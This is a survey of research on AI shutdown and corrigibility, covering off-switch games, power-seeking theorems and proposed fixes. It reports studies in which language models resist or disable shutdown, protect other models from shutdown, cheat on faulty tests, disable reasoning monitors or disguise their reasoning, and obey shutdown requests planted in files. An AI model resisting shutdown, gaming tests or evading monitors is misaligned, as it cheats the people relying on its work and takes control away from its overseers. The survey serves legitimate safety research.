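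The theorem shows that manipulation sometimes benefits a voter under any other rule, but not how often. A vote on whether to book one particular hotel has only two outcomes, so nobody gains by voting dishonestly. But a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how much people care. If the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, 10 to their friend Carol and −50 to Bob, the majority votes to book it, and the group has a combined loss of 30.

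### Making dishonesty expensive

Economists sometimes solve this problem by charging people for the losses they cause others. Fickinger and colleagues wanted a method without payments, so they proposed learning people's preferences from work that matters to them, which they call a collegial mechanism. Suppose Bob books hotels for his own trips, and R learns from his choices before booking one for the group. By choosing hotels he likes less, Bob could gain 40 from the group booking, but he would lose 10 on each of his own trips. Misleading R benefits him if he takes one trip beforehand, but not if he takes five.

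In the formal version, each person's payoff is w times the reward from their own demonstration plus the reward from what R does afterwards. If all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, lying loses a person at least w and gains them at most M, so people are honest when w is greater than M. If rewards can take any value, w must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. These bounds hold for a single choice. Over a task with many steps, the reward from R's actions could total more than M, and w would have to be higher.

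A smaller w also helps. Suppose three people vote on three hotels, with ties broken at random. Alice values the hotels at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for the second hotel and the other votes for the third. If Alice votes honestly, the hotels tie and she gets 0.33 on average. If she votes for the second hotel, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she must also stay once in the hotel she votes for, she loses 0.1 on that stay by lying and gains only 0.07 from the vote. When a person's own choice counts as much as R's, the share of all possible preferences for which lying can benefit the voter falls from one third to one ninth in this kind of vote.

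In the grid world, the strategic person became honest only when w was above about 100, which also raised the total payoff. This condition is severe because people's own work must matter far more to them than anything R does with what it learns. The method is therefore least useful for a very capable AI system, whose decisions people would have the most reason to influence.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to post racist comments within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

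Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a second mechanism, in which people take turns choosing and R carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This gives people a reason to reveal their full ranking. The mechanism limits how far the result can fall short of the best total, but the limit weakens as the number of options grows.

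The same difficulty affects the training of language models. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied people who compare pairs of outputs and may misreport their preferences to influence the result. With one existing method, a single person who does this can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But a method that always makes honesty the best strategy for each of k people can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit to them.

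Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median. If three people want hotels at €100, €150 and €200, the median stays at €150 even if the third asks for €500. Under additional assumptions, including that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, people gain little by lying, and the result approaches the highest total benefit to the group as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

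### Off-switch games with two AI systems

There is little theory about off switches for several AI systems. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, knew of only one earlier paper on the subject, and they leave games with several humans to future work. Their game has one noisily rational human and two AI systems. Each system can take its own action, wait for the human or switch itself off. If both wait, the human can allow both actions, either one or neither. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the two systems may have different beliefs about it.

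They first derive a simple rule for one system whose belief is a normal distribution. The system defers when the mean is within σ²/2β of zero, where σ is the standard deviation and β measures how error-prone H is.

In their main example, two AI systems each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. The rule gives a limit of 0.5, so each would defer if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each cell gives the payoff that the first system expects, then the payoff that the second expects:

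| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first prefers waiting, by 0.49 to 0.48. If the second waits or acts, the first prefers to act, and the second system's best reply is to act too. Both systems acting is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite moves from which neither system would want to depart alone. Two systems that would each defer to H on their own therefore both bypass H.

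They do so because a system that waits lets H run only the other campaign, which the waiting system expects to lose money. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other system acts, the rule for deference applies to what a system's own action would add. The first system expects its campaign to add 0.384, but because both campaigns share one budget, it is less uncertain about that figure and the limit falls to 0.16.

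This problem disappears if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. One system's contribution is then the same whether the other acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of systems that defer individually also defer as a group. Even a small bonus for acting together can break the result. A system that expects 0.4 from its own action defers alone, but a bonus of 0.15 brings the total to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

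The failure also depends on H making mistakes. A perfectly rational H who knows the payoffs always picks the best option available, and leaving her more options can never make the result worse. So waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the payoffs, and this remains true when each system averages over its own beliefs. The original theorem therefore still holds when a second AI system with the same goal is added. Deference to a fallible human can fail, however, and the systems in the advertising example were already close to the point where it does.

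Competition can undermine deference without any human error. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system would wait to consult its government if the other were off. If both wait, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system does best by matching the other's choice, so it should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that deference can depend on trust between the systems as well as on their beliefs about people.

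*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) considers two AI systems that are unsure which of two games they are playing. For some combinations of uncertainty and human reliability, both systems ask for supervision. But when one of the possible games puts them in conflict, so that each one's best move depends on the other's, a more rational human can make a system less willing to ask. This result comes from numerical solutions for particular payoffs, and the paper gives no general explanation for it.

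Dable-Heath and colleagues also model an AI system that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human is fully rational, shares the defender's goal and can see the attacker's move, the defender has a reason to ask the human whenever it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. If the human answers at random, the defender never does better by asking. Both results match those of the original game, because only the defender has an off switch to consider.

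### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments with language models also show that behaviour measured in isolation may not carry over to groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and registered the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. The agent could submit honest work that failed the test, report the fault, or break an explicit rule to pass. In most conditions, agents could see a record of their teammates' work.

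When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the difference between working alone and in a team came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

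A later experiment isolates the teammate's influence better because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat, compared with none, raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model Vaid used most and from 9% to 86% in an older model.

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

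Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, it had reached 30% of agents in networks where the honest ones stayed silent, but 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

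The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems.

These results are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break a rule in a group. They are only indirect evidence about off-switch games, because Vaid tested cheating, not deference to shutdown. Vaid's agents also seem to have changed their behaviour for a different reason than the system in the advertising game, which acts to keep a fallible human from choosing badly. They apparently took an accepted cheat as permission, as a working method to copy, or both. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more directly relevant to shutdown.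 It reports that all the models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model, in some cases by disabling a shutdown process.

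## Models that predict resistance to shutdown

Soares, Russell and others warned that AI systems might resist shutdown, and cases where a language model disables a shutdown process seem to confirm this. The simple game models behind those warnings still depend on their assumptions as heavily as the models that predict an AI will accept shutdown. In most of them, the AI, R, already knows its goal, so it learns nothing about that goal from an order to stop. The prediction can reverse if the order gives R information about its goal, or if R cares about obeying it.

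### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted to combine R's ordinary goals with a reward for shutting down. Suppose R's ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and shutdown is worth c if somebody does. R assigns a 50% probability to a press. It could give up 1 unit of work to lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%.

- Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c.
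- Making a press less likely is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75.
- Making a press more likely is worth 0.9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25.

R therefore leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lowers R's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A fixed c can also become outdated. Soares and colleagues point out that an R that won the lottery would expect more from its ordinary work and would then have a reason to prevent a press.

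Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the overseer, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, R takes an action a₁ before anyone decides about the button. If someone then presses it, R receives its shutdown reward, U_S, plus a correction:

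f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The first term gives R the utility it would have expected from its ordinary goals, U_N, without a press. The second cancels the shutdown reward that R expected. R's expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so R will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. R still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on what R does afterwards.

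But R now plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown orders would take an extra minute. R won't spend that minute, no matter how dangerous the machines would be if they kept running, because the correction makes up for the lower shutdown reward.

Soares and colleagues found a stranger failure. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to R if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But R could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula gives building the arm a value of 10. R therefore builds it, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. If R could not reach the button itself, it might do damage after a bad outcome so that people would press it.

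They thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem. The machines looked harder to fix, because an R that acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed cannot also spend effort on making sure it can still be shut down. Designers would have to decide how much ordinary work that effort is worth. Carey's later test of compensating rewards ran into a similar difficulty, since small differences in R's reward decided whether it went around the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and gives R the goal of being shut down, arguing that the risk of R manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

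*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reports that workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no really good solution to the button problem. It takes this as a sign that the problem is difficult, because "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier". That claim is too strong, since some complications do help. In the example above, a higher cost of manipulation widened the range of safe rewards, and in Freedman and Gleave's game of 100 rounds, letting H say "wait" restored deference. But realism does worsen the failure with the construction machines, because keeping a shutdown system working always takes some effort in practice.

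### What holds for most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals would give R a reason to avoid shutdown. The world in its model has a finite number of states, and R's goal assigns a reward to each. R always follows the best policy for its goal. Once it enters the off state, it can never leave.

Suppose R can either switch off or enter a hotel lobby that leads to nine rooms. It cannot stay in the lobby, but it can stay in any room forever, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If we assign any set of different rewards to the states in every possible way, the off state has a higher reward than all nine rooms in one tenth of the assignments, so R avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind by showing that whenever the off state is best, swapping its reward with a room's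 makes that room best. By "most" reward functions, they mean most of these assignments. The same reasoning shows that a far-sighted player of Pac-Man would avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's score.

This result depends on R's patience. If R cared only about its next reward, it would compare the off state with the lobby and prefer each in half of the assignments.

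Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite worlds that R can observe fully. They noted that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex tasks, but expected their main conclusions to carry over. They conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledged that nobody yet had a formal account of when seeking power means disempowering others. Their appendix includes a world in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

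Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner has since warned against a more basic mistake, which is treating a reward function as the goal of a trained system. Rewards change the system during training, but the system need not end up pursuing them. If so, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals that training is likely to produce.

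*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) shows how much the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. The paper replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where R counts sheep and can never leave. With 90 such states and nine rooms, the best final state is in Dreamland in 90 of every 99 assignments, so R enters Dreamland about 91% of the time. One could object that a sensible R would see no real difference between one dream and another, but Thorstad replies that this abandons the counting argument, which relied on treating every state as a separate opportunity.

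Thorstad also objects that an agent pursues its own values, not rearrangements of them. The fact that most rearrangements of a goal would favour staying on is little evidence about an R that has learned in training to stop when asked. These criticisms don't refute the theorem, but they show that it can't be used as a forecast.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in a 2023 extension, which assumes that R is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. In a new situation with many places to go, few of these functions favour shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that current systems learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. This makes the assumption of equal likelihood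 implausible, but training could still include too few shutdown requests for R to learn how to treat them.

*The Veto Variable* extends the coffee argument to every goal that requires R to keep running for some time, so it doesn't need to count goals or assume which ones are common. But the argument assumes that R treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, either as evidence about the goal or as a way to fix its own errors. If R is uncertain about its goal, it can instead have an incentive to allow shutdown, as in the off-switch game.

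*The Veto Variable* also accepts part of a criticism by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. He says we should not give "better than even odds" to an agent acting to promote its own survival. If we know the direction of an incentive but not its size, we cannot predict whether R will resist.

### One goal and many corrections

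Turner has made a separate argument about whether a consistent goal can leave R open to correction. In a version adapted to the hotel example, there are three hotels, A, B and C, and R cares only about where Alice finally stays. Alice is about to correct R so that it books A, whatever R would have preferred. R can accept the correction, or disable it and choose any of the three.

If R scores A highest, it has no reason to resist correction to A. Otherwise, it disables the correction and books the hotel it scores highest. With three hotels, R accepts correction to A in at most one third of the possible ways to give the hotels different scores. With 100 hotels, that share is at most 1%.

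Alice wants R to accept whichever correction she chooses. But R will accept A only if A scores at least as high as B and C, and the same condition applies to B and C. All three must therefore have the same score, and an R that values every outcome equally has no reason to do anything useful. R could instead value corrected outcomes more, so that it prefers any hotel Alice imposes to any hotel it chooses itself. But then, if she had no plans to correct it, R would have a reason to manipulate her into doing so.

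Turner's argument reproduces the difficulty described by Soares and colleagues, but without a special shutdown reward. It depends on R learning nothing from Alice's correction. In an assistance game, R learns from an order to book C that C is probably best for Alice, so it can accept different corrections while pursuing a single consistent goal. Turner's argument therefore applies to an R whose scores for the hotels are already fixed, including one that has finished learning or whose model leaves out Alice's real reason.

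Turner also acknowledges the simplifying assumption that people choose the correction independently of what R does beforehand. If R can influence which correction they choose, R has less reason to block correction and more reason to steer it.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general result that does not require R to maximise expected utility. R can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what R can expect if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

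The theorem states that R will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterwards. Thorstad sets out six assumptions behind it:

1. R's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. If R likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
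3. R prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
4. Moving probability between outcomes that R likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. R predicts what it would do later and uses this to value its present options.
6. R doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

The proof uses the fact that R ignores the tampering itself, so R can judge the three moves only by how likely each makes a press. If R prefers no press, its best move is the one that makes a press least likely.

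Thornley adds two results that make this harder to avoid. An R that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. If R is also patient enough to be useful, it will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the greater the loss it will accept.

Any R that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the assumptions, and Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to which one designers should give up. Thornley proposes removing R's preferences between histories of different lengths. Designers could instead drop the sixth assumption. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to R, shutdown is worth 0, and tampering lowers the probability of a press from 50% to 10%. Tampering raises R's expected payoff by 4, so an R that attached a penalty of more than 4 to tampering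 would leave the button alone. But Thornley argues that such an aversion would be difficult to train into an agent.

### A preference to stop when asked

Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it applies to R when someone has just asked it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem describes the dog's preferences when nobody has given an order, but safety depends on its preferences after an order.

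One way a request could change R's choice is by giving R evidence that staying on is dangerous. If the request convinces R that staying on has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and a 95% chance of gaining 10, staying on is worth an expected −40.5, and R prefers to shut down. This is consistent with all six assumptions, because the theorem then implies that R will try to cause a press. But the request has this effect only if R takes it seriously as evidence, which Carey's robot with the reversed sign did not.

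R might also care about respecting people's wishes. If so, it would not be indifferent to tampering with the button after a request, so the sixth assumption would fail.

This second escape is incomplete, because a preference to stop when asked can give R a reason to avoid being asked. Suppose R scores 10 if nobody asks it to stop, 0 if it stops when asked and −5 if it ignores the request. R then obeys every request but gains by hiding bad news that would prompt one. Thornley's reasoning applies to the request as it did to the button, unless R also objects to manipulating people. Thorstad requires that R not prevent requests when its actions would lead to catastrophe, but the dog example shows only that an agent can obey an order it has already heard.

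Thorstad's argument about catastrophe is stronger. For R to cause a catastrophe in this way, it would have to continue after people had warned it emphatically. Someone who predicts this must show that R will badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them. Thornley argues only that AI systems will not always do what people want, which is a much weaker claim. Carey's faulty robot shows how an R could misread every warning, but not how likely such an R is.

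### Shutdown experiments with language models

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. As Thorstad reports, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

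In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a similar task and described the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the model was facing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to comply with such a message | 84% |
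| A clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. The wording mattered a good deal. The clarified instructions that Schlatter's group had used worked less well in the same setting.

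Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a much broader test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and observed how seven newer models responded. A model could check whether a request carried its operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

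Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, and planted unauthorised requests in files that the models read. In that last test, stopping was the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most non-compliance:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
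| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low refusal rate can therefore hide a tendency to obey planted requests. When the models couldn't check who sent a request, Gemini rarely ignored real requests but usually obeyed planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests and almost all of the planted ones. When Fable 5 could check the sender, it obeyed every real request on this benchmark.

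### Unfinished tasks or unclear instructions

One reader of the Google DeepMind study argued that a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt its task is following exactly the reasoning that safety researchers had warned about. A member of the team replied that such resistance is narrower than a general tendency to preserve itself, and that clear instructions can override it.

The two explanations are compatible, since Russell's coffee robot has no survival drive either. Gemini complied every time when it had finished its task, as LeCun had said of a robot that has delivered the coffee. A clear statement that shutdown comes first works much like a penalty for touching the switch, because it makes obedience count for more than the task. The experiments therefore support the coffee model's mechanism for tasks that people assign, and they suggest that in these models the mechanism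 is weak enough for an instruction to overcome.

However, the evidence for that mechanism is ambiguous, because Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when Gemini had an earlier instruction to comply.

The stated reasons in *ShutdownMod* are also mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first. In the developer sessions, 26% put the task first, and in another 19% the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. About 61% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender cannot explain them all. Non-compliant responses were still less than 1% of all responses in the developer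 sessions.

Task completion is a poor explanation for why an AI model would protect another from shutdown. Fortune (2026) quotes the peer-preservation researchers, who suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The models may have picked this up from human writing. None of the button models includes such a motive, so although these results are evidence that AI models can resist shutdown, they don't support the button models' explanation of why.

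These experiments leave two predictions of the pessimistic models largely untested. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. The models they tested also had only the goals the task gave them, whereas Soares and Thornley worry about goals that developers did not intend and cannot change with a sentence in the prompt. One reader suggested repeating the maths experiment with a goal that comes from further training, and a member of the Google DeepMind team expected stronger resistance in that case.

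## Newer models that restore deference, and what they assume

In the off-switch game, R defers only because it expects H's answer to serve her interests. That reason disappears when H makes too many mistakes or R misunderstands her. Newer proposals give R other reasons to accept correction, or remove its reasons to resist. Each avoids an assumption that failed in the earlier models but relies on a new one.

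### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives R five separate objectives, with the most weight on deference. In a simpler version with two objectives, suppose R thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and that she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 38.45, so R doesn't ask if the booking is its only objective. Suppose R also gains w points if it asks, and loses w points if it books without asking or switches itself off. Asking then scores 38.45 + w and booking scores 40 − w, so R asks if w is above 0.775.

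That threshold depends on R's beliefs and on how often Alice errs. If w is above 90, the most any booking could be worth, R asks regardless of its beliefs, because asking always scores above 0 and booking always scores below 0.

The full list, from the heaviest weight to the lightest, is:

1. **Deference.** R gains a point for waiting for H and loses one for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** R loses points if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
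3. **Truthfulness.** R gains a point if everything it tells H is true and loses one otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** R loses points if it changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.**

R maximises the weighted sum. The weights differ by enough that R never gives up deference, honesty or low impact for the sake of the task.

A negative result motivates this design. Nayebi proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutdown earns no reward, R can rewrite its own reward, and its reward function wrongly counts some catastrophes as good. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of at most 1 per round, and R values each round's reward at 90% of the one before. Working forever is worth at most 10, but rewriting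 the reward to 2.1 per round is worth 21, so R rewrites it.

The result is less informative than it sounds because it assumes that tampering yields more than twice the reward of any legitimate action. The result would also apply to the weighted sum, which is a single number. A later version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for changing R's own objectives, but the penalty deters R only if it outweighs the rewards R could give itself.

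The main theorem is about a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which R can also send H messages. Every optimal R waits for H, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and pursues the task within those limits. This holds whatever each of them knows and however often H errs, because R's reward for asking doesn't depend on H's answer. Always asking lowered the payoff in the file deletion game, but it need not do so here because R can send messages.

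One doubtful step in the proof assumes that R can always find a true message that keeps its impact at zero. If the action H approves has an impact of its own, R scores better on its fourth objective when she refuses. R could then choose true but one-sided facts to persuade her to refuse.

### What the ranking does not guarantee

An R that always defers, however unreliable H is, can still do harm, because whether deferring helps depends on H's reliability. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and H approves everything, so R asks, acts and leaves her with the worse result. The proof that R benefits H on average therefore requires two assumptions: that she stops R whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

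The paper also proves a limit on the chance of failure when R has learned its objectives imperfectly. The abstract states this result in terms of average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, so it does not cover a measure of honesty that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in one rare case.

Patience causes a more basic problem. Suppose R gains 1 point each time it asks, loses 1 each time it acts alone and earns nothing once it is off. It knows that Alice will switch it off if it asks now, but not if it asks later. Asking now earns R 1 point in total. If R values each round at 90% of the one before, acting alone now loses it 1 point but lets it earn the equivalent of 9 by asking in every later round. R therefore acts alone, for much the same reason as the coffee robot. If it valued each round at only 30% of the one before, it would ask.

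The guarantee for many rounds reflects this. According to the paper, suitable weights exist only if R values each round at less than about a third of the one before. That limit is too high, because raising the fourth weight also means raising the three above it, which lowers the limit to about 9%. The paper suggests capping rewards for more patient agents, but capping the task reward doesn't help, since the 9% limit applies even if the task is worth nothing.

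Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually stops, which no general procedure can predict. This limit matters if an attacker alters R after its release. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a check based on sample runs can miss a very rare failure.

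### A goal that gains nothing from avoiding updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts with almost any goal and changes how R is rewarded for pursuing it. The method has three parts:

1. R gets the option of refusing updates, including shutdown orders, at no cost.
2. When R chooses an action, it immediately receives the value that the action would have under the original goal if R refused all updates. It cares about no later reward.
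3. R gets a small bonus for choosing to accept updates.

Suppose the coffee robot faces a 1% chance of a shutdown order, and a detour to disable the switch costs it 0.005. With a bonus of 0.1, its choices have these values:

| R's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses orders | 1 | 1 |
| Goes straight there, accepts orders | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Disables the switch, refuses orders | 0.995 | 0.995 |
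| Disables the switch, accepts orders | 0.995 | 1.095 |

The transformed R goes straight to the coffee and shuts down if someone tells it to. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown order, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own survival, and that R performs as well as before until an order arrives. The comparison assumes that the world responds to R's actions, not to its goal. Unlike the off-switch theorem, the proof doesn't require R to be uncertain about human values or even to care about them.

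But R still chooses its actions as though no update would take effect. If disabling the switch leaves R no worse off, R is indifferent to doing so, and Hudson notes that designers must ensure interference leaves R at least slightly worse off. If dismantling the switch yields useful parts, R will dismantle it, just as Carey's robot went around the button when doing so brought a small gain. An extended version penalises R for building agents that resist updates, but it needs a list of the actions that would create such agents.

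The method also protects only the channels that designers have designated for updates. In Hudson's first experiment, R had to cross two tiles that each sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The intended behaviour was to accept the signal from the designated tile and disable the other. These are the results at the designated tile over 64 training runs, with both tiles active at the start:

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the signal |
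|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

Since the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed R accepted almost every order. The R that could not refuse orders usually prevented them instead. In a second experiment, about picking fruit, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation. However, the R given this reward sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to go and get updated.

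Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. When the models' goal was simply to pass and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. With the transformed goal they still cheated 92.2% of the time, so the transformation made them accept oversight without making them honest. These results are only weak evidence that training would instil such a goal, because earlier experiments had shown that clear instructions can greatly reduce resistance to shutdown.

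### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley's proposal removes the preference that makes R care about the shutdown button. A trajectory is a sequence of actions and their results. R prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. It will try to do well in whatever time it has, without giving anything up to get more time.

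Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents this way in small grid worlds where the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent makes every available length equally likely. They also measured usefulness, the number of coins an agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in the same number of steps. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

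Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose R can collect one coin in two steps, or press the button and collect two coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses it and gets two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 1.5 on average, yet its usefulness is 100% because it collects as many coins as possible for each length of run. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

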